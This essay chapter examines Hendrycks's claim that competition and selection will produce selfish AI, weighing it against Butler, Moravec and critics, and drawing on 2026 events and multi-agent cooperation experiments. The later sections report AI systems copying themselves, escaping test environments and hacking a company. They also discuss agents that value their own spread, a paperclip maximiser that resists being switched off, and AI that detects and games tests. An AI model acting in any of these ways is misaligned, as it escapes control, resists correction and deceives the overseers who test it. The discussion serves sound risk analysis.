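A government does not always act as one selector either. Hendrycks notes that in 2010 the US Department of Agriculture was paying for a campaign to make Americans eat more cheese, while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. He uses the case to show that the parts of an organisation can work against its overall aims. It is also a reason to think that the state has become a source of pressure without ceasing to be a brake, and that different parts of it may play the two roles at the same time.

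### A 10 per cent risk against certain defeat

Hendrycks's starkest example of a forced choice is a hypothetical war. One side's leaders estimate that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them. If the leaders refuse while the enemy goes ahead, they are certain to lose the war. People at war often think their survival depends on winning, so rational leaders may accept the risk, even though losing control could kill everyone on Earth.

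Suppose autonomous weapons guarantee victory as long as they stay under control, the chance of losing control is 10%, and refusing to grant autonomy means defeat. Granting autonomy then does less harm on average whenever losing control would be less than ten times as bad as defeat. Leaders who expect defeat to destroy their nation may think losing control would be hardly any worse. For people in neutral countries, who might lose little from the defeat of either side but would lose everything in a global catastrophe, losing control would be far more than ten times as bad.

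The result depends heavily on the certainty of defeat. If refusing autonomy meant a 60 per cent chance of defeat and granting it meant a 50 per cent chance, granting it would have the lower expected loss only if C were less than 1.5 times L. Leaders rarely know that they will lose, so the example is an extreme case.

It also treats the enemy's decision as fixed, although the enemy faces the same choice. Suppose that each side that grants autonomy runs a separate 10 per cent risk of losing control, which would be equally disastrous for both sides. If both sides make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one grants autonomy, it wins unless it loses control. The table gives the average harm to one side, in units of L, when C is three times L.

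| | Enemy refuses autonomy | Enemy grants autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side refuses** | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| **Own side grants** | 0.30 | 0.98 |

Each side does better to grant autonomy, whatever the other does. But when both grant it, each side's average loss is 0.98 instead of 0.50, and the chance that somebody loses control rises to 19 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. On these assumptions, it arises whenever C is between half of L and five times L. If C is more than five and a half times L, each side does better to refuse, whatever the other does. Leaders would therefore avoid the dilemma without a treaty if they considered a global catastrophe that much worse than their own defeat.

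The example supports Butler's point that competition can make people choose machines they would rather not have. It doesn't show what kind of machine competition favours in peacetime, when a company that declines a risky system may lose a little business but still survive.

### Selection by people as domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that companies and governments choose AI systems under competitive pressure. Their main objection is that this kind of choosing is domestication, and that domesticated creatures evolve differently from wild ones.

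Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and feral if the animals have escaped and choose their own mates. House cats are an intermediate case. Most choose their own mates, so many biologists regard their domestication as incomplete. The cats in Butler's 1862 dialogue had gone completely feral.

Boudry and Friederich argue that, by this test, AI is still domesticated. With OpenAI's language models, people decided what to build and when to release it. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving altered copies of itself. Some engineers use genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by repeatedly varying candidate programs and keeping the best, but people decide when to start the process and what to do with the results.

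Dogs show why it matters who does the selecting. They meet the Lewontin conditions, since they vary, they resemble their parents, and some leave more offspring than others. But breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, often killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding, and the result is the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts for AI. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects the same of machines that learn. He argues that a system that did not do what people wanted would "soon die out", and that those that served people slightly better would multiply.

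Critics accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses a broad one, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems evolve, and then a narrow one, which covers only blind selection in the wild, to predict what they will become. The accusation is largely fair. Nobody bred lions or cuckoos, so their behavior provides little evidence about an AI system that has to please a buyer.

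Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that the objection is only partly reassuring. If an army bred AI systems for lethality, those systems would be domesticated, because people would control their reproduction, but they would be unsafe, as are dogs bred for viciousness. With domestication, the two write, "everything depends on the desires of the breeders", and Hendrycks was already worried about the desires of companies and armies.

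Breeders need not intend the result, either. Before Darwin introduced natural selection in the *Origin*, he described two kinds of selection by people. In methodical selection, a breeder works towards a particular result. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best, and the breed changes without anyone planning it. Companies that replace each AI agent with one that earns slightly more are selecting in this unconscious way, because they control each replacement but nobody has chosen the long-term result. Unconscious selection describes Hendrycks's second story better than deliberate breeding or natural selection in the wild does.

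### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich then ask whether competition might make breeders choose dangerous systems anyway. In reply, they cite two older technologies that became safer while companies competed to sell them.

They argue that airlines competed on safety because passengers cared about it above all, and that an airline that neglected it could go out of business. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

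Hendrycks uses aviation too, but he credits regulation for its safety. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft design before it enters service, and deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge the regulators' role. Because airlines faced both competition and regulation, the record doesn't show how safe competition alone would have made them.

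Aviation also had an advantage that AI may lack. Plane crashes harm passengers and make the news, so customers have both the motive and the information to punish a careless airline. An AI agent that breaks the law to increase its owner's profits harms other people, who may never find out, so its owner has much less reason to switch to a safer one.

The other example is nuclear power. It became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting accidents and waste, though some early critics had feared that energy companies would compete to build cheap reactors and let safety slip. Fears that it would spread weapons also proved doubtful. Some countries used civilian programmes to help build bombs, but others agreed to give up weapons plans in exchange for help with civilian reactors.

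Boudry and Friederich add that some analysts think safety rules became so strict that they held the industry back. This makes nuclear power weak evidence that competition produces safety, because rules that strict probably explain much of the industry's safety record. The case shows instead that governments can effectively restrain a dangerous technology when they are willing to accept slower growth. They may be less willing if they expect the technology to decide a war.

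Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI differs from these technologies. One is its wider range of uses. Regulators can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, but a general AI system could cause harm in too many ways to list. Boudry and Friederich concede that this may make AI difficult to regulate, but they see no reason why it should favour selfishness, since a system with many uses will face many kinds of test.

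The other difference is that engineers understand how a reactor works, but not how a large AI system reaches its results. Boudry and Friederich reply that such opacity was normal in breeding until recently, because breeders knew nothing about DNA. Their work sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again, but they were still selecting deliberately. That is a good answer to the claim that opacity makes selection blind, but the potato example also shows that deliberate selection can have harmful results.

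### Whether a forced choice is natural selection

Hendrycks replies to an objection like this in an appendix. He argues that artificial selection is powerful only where a designer works on a single agent without competitive pressure. In a market, developers who remove selfish traits may make their agents less successful, and other developers can keep building selfish ones. Once an agent is part of important systems, it may also be too late to select against it, much as nobody can now shut down the internet and rebuild it with better security.

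More radically, Hendrycks rejects the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He writes that people nominally in control often have to act on behalf of competitive forces. If someone picks an AI system because it makes their company more competitive, he is willing to count the choice as natural selection, and by that standard almost the whole AI industry is already subject to it. He cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology.

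Boudry and Friederich agree that the Lewontin conditions can hold regardless of who does the selecting. But they argue that who selects is decisive for which traits spread, and their argument is the stronger one here. Competition can force a choice without favouring selfishness. An airline that must invest in safety or lose its passengers is under competitive pressure, so by Hendrycks's definition safer aircraft are also a product of natural selection. Knowing that a process is natural selection therefore doesn't help us predict whether it will produce safe machines or dangerous ones.

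But the comparison with dogs leaves out the competitive pressure that Hendrycks identified. A family that picks a gentle dog does not lose its income to a neighbour with a fierce one. To judge how much competition determines the selection, one can ask whether the people in charge would choose differently if their rivals had to make the same choice. If they would, their preferences are a poor guide to the machines they will build.

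### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry considers this close to his and Friederich's distinction between domestication and blind evolution. The companies and armies Hendrycks describes are breeders in this sense, while Moravec's space wildlife is an ecosystem.

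The two camps disagree about whether a breeder can remain in control. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says in its summary *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that animal breeders selected traits that had no effect on the breeders' control over reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for instance, is no better at escaping. AI developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people and escaping from them. People could therefore lose control by selecting for intelligence, even if they wanted only docile systems. A developer without competitors would face this danger too, so it adds to Hendrycks's argument.

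According to the same summary, if control over reproduction is imperfect, selection will most strongly favour traits that help a system escape that control, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The comparison holds only once some systems have escaped and gone on multiplying, as bacteria that survive a drug do. An AI system that breaks out of a test and is then shut down leaves no descendants, unless developers reuse the training that produced it.

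Boudry replied in the same journal that AI was not yet close to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In their July response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can itself go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Simple arithmetic supports this point. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

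In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders judged dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding their genes. This is true, but a badly bred dog can hurt only the people near it, whereas a developer can sell the same faulty AI system to millions of customers at once.

They also disagree about how close AI is to going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They say these abilities did not evolve but could make evolution possible. Boudry maintains that people have always kept AI under "total domestication". A reader objected that an agent system running on OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Total" does look too strong after that incident,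 but ferality also requires copies that persist, vary and compete, and a single break-in doesn't meet those conditions.

In replies to other readers, Boudry offers computer viruses and worms as a reassuring precedent. They have spread on their own since the 1980s without taking over the internet, because an industry works to find and remove them. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, since he and Friederich say that most viruses have no source of mutations. If so, forty years of experience with viruses shows how well people cope with programs that copy themselves, but not with programs that also evolve.

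Even if machines escaped human control, blind selection might not follow. Boudry and Friederich point out that highly intelligent systems could plan their own successors, as Moravec's fourth generation does. The machines themselves would then do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich are right that this would not be natural selection, but people would still have lost control.

In practice the camps disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The harder problem may be telling when a breeder scenario has turned into an ecosystem. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks says people and their many AI systems already form an ecosystem, in which every new model adds variation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction between breeder scenarios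 and ecosystems useful but say it will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want assessors to examine the whole system in which a model operates, not only the model.

### Two tests from 2026

Two events involving Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bear on the dispute. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Nine months later, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

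The decision fits Hendrycks's account well. A company that pauses alone falls behind while its rivals carry on, so even a developer that worries about safety has a reason to abandon a promise to pause. Anthropic gave up a commitment to act alone, which suggests that it might have kept a pause that bound everyone. But competition may not be the whole explanation, because a company can also abandon a promise after deciding that the danger is smaller than it thought or that the promise was badly designed. Boudry and Friederich could add that Anthropic's staff still decide which models to release. The decision loosened a constraint on the company but does not show that Claude itself became more selfish.

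The other event concerns the state as a customer. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

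Here the state opposed restrictions on AI instead of imposing them. A developer tried to limit how people could use its system, and a military customer treated the developer's influence as a defect. Hendrycks predicts pressure in this direction, towards weaker side-constraints. Yet the Pentagon also acted as a breeder, since it knew it wanted a system that obeyed its user and chose accordingly. Boudry and Friederich list obedience among the traits that domestication can favour, but a perfectly obedient system would also carry out the surveillance and attacks that Anthropic wanted to rule out.

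Anthropic stayed in business after the designation, and commercial customers evidently kept buying the products the Pentagon had rejected. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July. In October, a month after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

This doesn't prove that customers valued the limits. They may have bought Claude because it was good at their work, and the limits spread with it, as white paws might spread among cats bred for cunning. Limits that spread this way would offer little protection, because customers would leave as soon as a competitor sold an equally capable system without the limits.

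When selectors disagree, the outcome depends on how much each buys. Suppose that half of all AI systems have strict limits, and that buyers then place a hundred new orders. Commercial customers place ninety and choose strict systems 60 per cent of the time, while the military places ten and chooses only loose ones. Strict systems receive 54 orders, so their share rises despite the military's preference. If commercial customers instead divide their orders evenly, strict systems receive only 45, and their share falls because of the military's ten orders.

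## Why selection is expected to produce selfish AI

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI agents, even though strict limits on AI systems can spread if enough buyers want them. Much of his case depends on what he means by "selfish".

### What Hendrycks means by selfishness

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. An animal's information is mainly its genes, while an AI agent's information would include its code, design and any behaviour that later systems copy from it.

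Selfishness in this sense doesn't require malice and can even look like self-sacrifice. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but it shares much of its genetic information with its sisters and the queen, and its death helps that information spread. Hendrycks therefore counts the bee as selfish, and he says the same of AI systems that are altruistic towards one another but not towards people.

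In an appendix, Hendrycks distinguishes selfishness from collusion, power-seeking and self-preservation, each of which can help a selfish agent or hold it back. An agent could collude with its competitors, but if they carry different information, it may do better to compete. It could hoard power, but it may spread further by giving some of that power to its offspring. Hendrycks notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where they have no predators. The agent could also try to preserve itself, but in an emergency it may spread more of its information by dying to save its relatives.

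Selfish agents can still cooperate, as people do when both sides gain or when they fear punishment or guilt. Hendrycks claims that AI systems will by default have no such reasons to cooperate with humans, and defends this by reviewing the main explanations of cooperation in nature.

### The advantage of weaker side-constraints

Hendrycks first argues, as in his second story, that agents with weaker side-constraints do better because they have more options. Extra options never hurt an agent that chooses perfectly, but real agents misjudge risks, and a strict rule protects them from their own mistakes. The argument also depends on everyone else treating agents with weak and strong constraints alike. A supplier who knows that an agent will cheat when it pays may demand cash in advance or refuse to deal with it.

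In his 1994 talk, Moravec argued that trustworthy machines living in space will find it "far easier than cheaters" to take part in exchanges and joint ventures, because long-lived minds that can remember billions of others will give reputation great weight. If so, a strict side-constraint is an asset when others can verify it, and Hendrycks's premise is strongest for constraints that outsiders cannot check.

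### Reciprocity, kinship and groups

Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed. Biologists explain some help of this kind by reciprocity, in which the recipient may return the help later or a reputation for helping may attract help from others.

Suppose that a helper gives up c now and gets back b later with probability p. Helping is worthwhile on average if p × b is greater than c. If c is 1 and b is 3, helping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a return is above one third. If c is still 1 but b is at most 0.5, helping isn't worthwhile even when the return is certain. Hendrycks expects humans, as the recipients of help, to move from the first case to the second as AI systems surpass them. He says people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer in return.

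Hendrycks also grants that reciprocity can be a habit or disposition, without any calculation. An agent with a habit of helping people might therefore keep helping them after they had stopped being useful, until agents without the habit displaced it.

Kin selection explains help between relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping if r × b is greater than c, where r is the relatedness of the two parties, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a gene for helping them can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states the rule backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, but this error does not affect his conclusion. Humans and AI systems are hardly related. He adds that we are much more closely related to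 cows and would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

Hendrycks also expects AI systems to favour one another. Hamilton's rule supports this for copies of the same system, which have a relatedness (r) of 1. It gives much less reason to expect favouritism between systems from rival developers, because relatedness measures shared inheritance rather than general similarity.

Moravec would also question whether humans and machines are unrelated, since he thinks machines inherit human culture. But that kinship would protect people only while they remained important carriers of the culture, and he expects machines to take over that role.

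The last of these mechanisms is group selection. Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most others. Hendrycks replies that a group of AI systems alone would outcompete a group of humans and AI systems unless the humans added something. Group selection can also make outsiders worse off, as it may have done among chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack other troops mercilessly. His arguments about reciprocity and group selection both assume that humans will eventually contribute nothing of value.

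### Whether intelligence would bring morality

A more intelligent system might also be more moral. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people have gradually widened the circle of those they think deserve compassion, from the family and the tribe to other nations and races. AI systems might continue this process and include humans.

Hendrycks thinks this is possible, but he points out that anyone who relies on it must accept that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems will act on them. If each of these claims independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 51 per cent.

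Hendrycks spends the most time on the second claim. A utilitarian AI system, which aims at the greatest total pleasure, might decide that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with digital minds. One that followed Immanuel Kant would not lie to people or kill them, but in his view it would not have to care whether they lived well. John Rawls asked what society people would design if they did not know their place in it. People who try this thought experiment seldom consider that they might be cows, and AI systems might likewise fail to consider that they might be humans.

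These examples show that morality in an AI system would not guarantee human safety, but they do not show that AI systems will be selfish. A system that replaced humanity to increase total happiness would be acting on a moral principle, even though the result would be disastrous.

The argument also has a wider gap. Reciprocity, kinship and group selection explain how cooperation arises without anyone breeding for it. Even if they are ruled out, people might still produce cooperation deliberately, through the incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that Hendrycks treats separately as possible remedies.

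### Fitness convergence

Hendrycks thinks selection could eventually shape the values of AI systems as well as their behaviour. If some systems can rewrite their own code, they can change their goals, and those that value their own propagation above everything else will outcompete the rest. He calls this fitness convergence. Beauty, pleasure and affection would disappear because agents that devoted resources to them would spread more slowly.

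Even a small handicap can nearly eliminate a trait if selection lasts long enough. Suppose that half of a population cares only about spreading, while the other half also uses a little of its resources for music and therefore grows 1 per cent more slowly in each generation. After a hundred generations, the music lovers make up about 27 per cent of the population. After a thousand, they are about one in 23,000.

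Fitness convergence resembles an older idea, instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich describe but leave outside the scope of their paper. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek survival and resources. For example, a system told to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone switches it off. This reasoning applies even to a single agent with no copies or competitors, and the agent's final goal is still to make paperclips. Fitness convergence describes how a population changes, eventually producing agents that value spreading as an end in itself.

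Hendrycks doubts that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do well among rivals without such an obsession. But instrumental convergence implies that a patient paperclip maker would see that it must first spread, and could keep up by spreading as eagerly as any rival while putting off the paperclips. As long as it waited, selection would not favor its rivals over it. The music lovers could survive in the same way by postponing their concerts, but if the competition never ended, they would have to postpone them forever.

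It is also unclear why an agent would choose to change its values. An agent that loves music has a reason to keep that love, since there would be less music without it. Values are more likely to shift because developers alter them, or because copying errors produce altered versions, some of which spread.

Humans show that selection can leave values it does not favor in place for a very long time. Humans are the product of billions of years of selection, yet, as Boudry and Friederich note, birth rates have fallen in many countries as people have grown richer. However, Hendrycks's argument is about agents that can rewrite their own motives, which people cannot do.

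### Butler's kindness and Moravec's inheritance

Butler expected a gentler outcome because he thought machines would continue to need people. In his 1863 letter, he writes that if every animal in Britain except man died and no help could come from abroad, the loss of human life would be fearful. He argues that machines would fare as badly or worse without humans, and concludes that the interests of humans and machines are inseparable.

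Butler later made the condition explicit. In the treatise against machines, those who accept the coming change say that nobody need worry about human happiness while people remain "in any way profitable to the machines". Hendrycks could agree with that, but unlike Butler he expects people to stop being useful to the machines. Even in Butler's letter, this might happen if the machines develop reproductive organs.

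Dependence is a weak guarantee of kindness. Butler claims in his letter, probably as a joke, that the human use of meat has made animals happier. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock now account for more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals. Being useful to humans has greatly increased the evolutionary fitness of pigs, but farmers can depend on pigs without treating them well.

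Moravec relied on upbringing instead. Charles Platt's 1995 Wired profile, *Superhumanism*, quotes him as saying that robots "in our thrall" would learn everything they knew from people, and that their goals would be "imitations of ours". Platt himself adds that later machines would develop from this first programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA, and so should keep many human priorities.

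In his 1994 talk, Moravec argues that such robots would serve willingly. Enslaving a person takes force and constant vigilance because it goes against the person's inherited motives, but engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role. He points out that evolution has already produced worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers. This is a good reply to the assumption that every intelligent creature must want to dominate.

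However, Moravec limits the reassurance to machines under human direction. He expects companies stranded in space to alter themselves without human voters to guide them, and their built-in laws to matter less and less. He thinks they will probably keep much of their old decency to protect their reputations. Even so, "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", and neighbours are likely to eat any machine that falls behind. He told Platt that humanity would not last long once such machines took an interest in Earth, although they might recreate people in simulations.

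Hendrycks reaches a darker conclusion than Butler because he assumes that machines will eventually stop depending on humans. He differs from Moravec mainly on timing. Moravec expects machines' values to drift after they have left human supervision, whereas Hendrycks expects the drift to begin in ordinary companies, while people still write the instructions. This is a bolder claim, because competition would have to override designers who can still object.

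### Two meanings of selfish

Boudry and Friederich object that "selfish" has a different meaning when biologists apply it to genes than it has in ordinary speech. Richard Dawkins called genes selfish as a metaphor, and stressed that selfish genes can produce altruistic animals. A cocker spaniel's genes are as selfish as a wolf's in this metaphorical sense, but it doesn't follow that the spaniel is dangerous.

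Boudry and Friederich would call an AI agent selfish in the ordinary sense if its unconditional goals included its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers wanted. Such an agent would need to understand what it is and how it affects the world. A chess program would not qualify because, although it has a goal of sorts, it does not know that it exists.

Hendrycks states his definition of selfishness openly, but he also writes in his introduction that selfish AI agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". That is a claim about motives, and it does not follow from the definition. Cocker spaniels, for example, are eager to cooperate with humans, and their genes have spread very well.

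Under the definition, selfish behaviour also often comes at the expense of others, which makes it dangerous. But whether a trait spreads at human expense depends on who is selecting.

### Jobs and comparative advantage

Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" very broadly. His examples include AI systems that say "ouch", charm their users, help people build more capable but less understandable systems, or automate a task and leave many people jobless. By that standard the electronic calculator was selfish, because it put clerks who did sums for a living out of work. If every labour-saving machine counts as selfish, influential AI systems will almost certainly be selfish, but that conclusion is no longer alarming.

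Hendrycks could reply that the tasks machines take over add up. The calculator took over one kind of work and left people plenty of others, but he expects AI to surpass humans at everything. It would then matter whether people who are worse than AI at every task still had something to sell.

David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or check 20 sets of accounts, while a person can draft one contract or check two sets of accounts. In the time it takes to check one set of accounts, the AI system could draft five contracts, but the person could draft only half of one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in checking accounts.

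Suppose the AI system gives the person one contract for each set the person checks. In an hour, the person gets two contracts instead of drafting one. The AI system saves six minutes of checking, drafts ten contracts in that time, and keeps eight after giving the person two. Both gain, although the AI system is a hundred times faster at drafting and ten times faster at checking. Hendrycks's comparison with ravens therefore overlooks that a party can be far less capable and still be worth trading with.

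But the argument does not show that the inferior party can live on the proceeds. The AI system's owner would never pay more for the person's hour than the cost of the six minutes of machine time it saves. If machine time costs $10 an hour, the wage cannot exceed $1. A person who needs $3 an hour to survive would starve despite gaining from the trade. If machine time falls to $1 an hour, the maximum wage falls to 10 cents. And if explaining the work and checking the results takes more than six minutes of machine time, the owner has no reason to trade at all.

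People might still live on income from property or from taxes on automated industry, as Moravec proposed, but they would then depend on laws rather than on being useful. Ricardo's example also assumes that both sides respect ownership, but an agent strong enough to take what it wants has less reason to buy it.

### Cooperation in populations of language models

Researchers have begun to test whether cooperation survives selection among AI agents. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents built on language models played a game of giving over ten generations. The top half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5.

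In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a method that Willis and colleagues introduced in 2025. Four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who defected got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. Prompts told the models to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies. There were three styles of prompt, giving twelve combinations of model and style.

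Populations of twelve agents then competed. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and the copies replaced other agents until one attitude had taken over. Each combination and starting condition was run 500 times. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, to imitate mistakes.

| Starting population | Aggressive wins expected by chance | Aggressive wins observed | Combinations above chance |
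|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, no noise | 33% | 2–27% | 0 of 12 |
| Equal numbers, noise | 33% | 14–40% | 3 of 12 |
| Aggressive majority, no noise | 67% | 12–65% | 0 of 12 |
| Aggressive majority, noise | 67% | 52–77% | 3 of 12 |

Selection usually worked against aggression because aggressive strategies scored poorly against each other. This held even where aggressive agents won most runs because they had started as the majority. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote strategies from the basic prompt, aggressive ones scored about 1 point a round against each other, while cooperative ones scored nearly 3. The cooperative strategies also resisted exploitation, cooperating 99 per cent of the time with each other but only about 30 per cent of the time with aggressive opponents.

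Aggression did better when the models criticised and revised their own strategies. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised aggression's share of wins from 2 to 23 per cent in the equal, noise-free populations. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a later study of hundreds of agents by Willis and colleagues, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the whole society.

Hendrycks can accept most of these results, because he expects reciprocity to emerge among AI systems. Zúñiga Bolívar's populations included no humans, and every player could reward or punish every other, a power Hendrycks expects people to lose. A closer test of his premise would include some players who had less and less to offer as the game went on.

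Differences between models cast further doubt on a general drift towards selfishness. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent for Google's. Both companies face fierce competition, so competition alone cannot explain why their models moved in opposite directions. The figures also depend on the test, since an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini, was the most cooperative in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment.

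An experiment from October 2026 bears on how selection might weaken side-constraints, though it did not measure cooperation. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using reworded instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right.

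In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. At first they used about 309 tokens a round, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in its fifth round. By the end they used about 160, and accuracy had fallen to 10 per cent. In a third set of runs, where agents were replaced at random, accuracy did not fall.

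Agents that wrote out less of their working saved money but made more mistakes, so selection for low cost also removed accuracy, even though nobody had selected for wrong answers. Side-constraints could disappear in the same way if obeying them takes extra work that customers do not pay for. But the first market, which began with the same kind of agents, produced accurate ones because mistakes there were expensive.

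## Deception as a trait that selection favours

Agents in the simulated market became less accurate when they were not penalised for mistakes. The obvious remedy is to check their work, but this lets agents succeed by doing well only on the check. Hendrycks expects competition to favour such agents, a possibility that Butler and Moravec hardly considered.

### Butler's open machines and Moravec's rogue corporation

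Butler's machines gain power by being useful, and in *Erewhon* they conceal nothing. People fail to notice their own growing dependence, but the machines do nothing to hide it. Butler does hint at a plot when he writes that they "serve that they may rule", and the treatise includes the accusation that they prey on people's preference for material over spiritual interests. Neglected machines retaliate openly, by smashing things or refusing to work. The passage closest to describing guile is about a potato, which has "a certain low cunning" because its shoots find their way out of a dark cellar.

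The treatise warns against trusting "the moral sense of any machine", but it never discusses a machine that fakes one. The practised deceivers in the novel are people, such as the professors at the Colleges of Unreason, who argue for things they know to be untrue because they are terrified of "giving themselves away". Butler saw how an institution can teach its members to hide what they think, but he did not apply the idea to machines.

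Moravec came closer to this idea when an interviewer, Platt, pressed him. Moravec's robot-run corporations would follow built-in laws and pay the taxes that support humanity, but they would also compete with one another. Platt asked whether they would look for loopholes, steal from each other and cheat on their taxes. Moravec replied that "some kind of malfunction" might produce a "rogue corporation". Law-abiding companies would then suppress it, economically or by force, and antitrust rules would break up any company that grew dangerously large. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said everything would depend on how people built it.

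Moravec therefore treats the rogue as a malfunction, and he does not say whether it would lie. Platt's question is closer to Hendrycks's argument than Moravec's answer is, because competition would reward cheating on taxes, which requires concealment. Suppose two robot companies each earn 10 per cent a year on their assets and reinvest whatever remains after tax. The honest one pays half its profit in tax and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the cheat pays none and grows by 10 per cent. If they start at the same size, the cheat is about ten times as large after fifty years. A malfunction this profitable would become common unless the police provisions worked.

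### Tests that reward passing the test

Hendrycks starts from the fact that developers can reward only what they observe. The US government required cars to pass emissions tests because it wanted cleaner cars, but Volkswagen installed software that changed how the engine ran during a test, so its cars passed and then polluted more on the road. Similarly, high-stakes school exams can reward cheating as well as learning, and elections reward promises. George H. W. Bush promised "no new taxes" in 1988, won, and later raised taxes.

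The Volkswagen emissions case shows that a test can reward deception, but not how evolution could produce it, since engineers wrote the software on purpose. The software recognised a test by cues such as a steering wheel that never turned, and researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI system that understood its situation would be harder to catch this way, because it could look for many more cues and notice when testers had removed the familiar ones.

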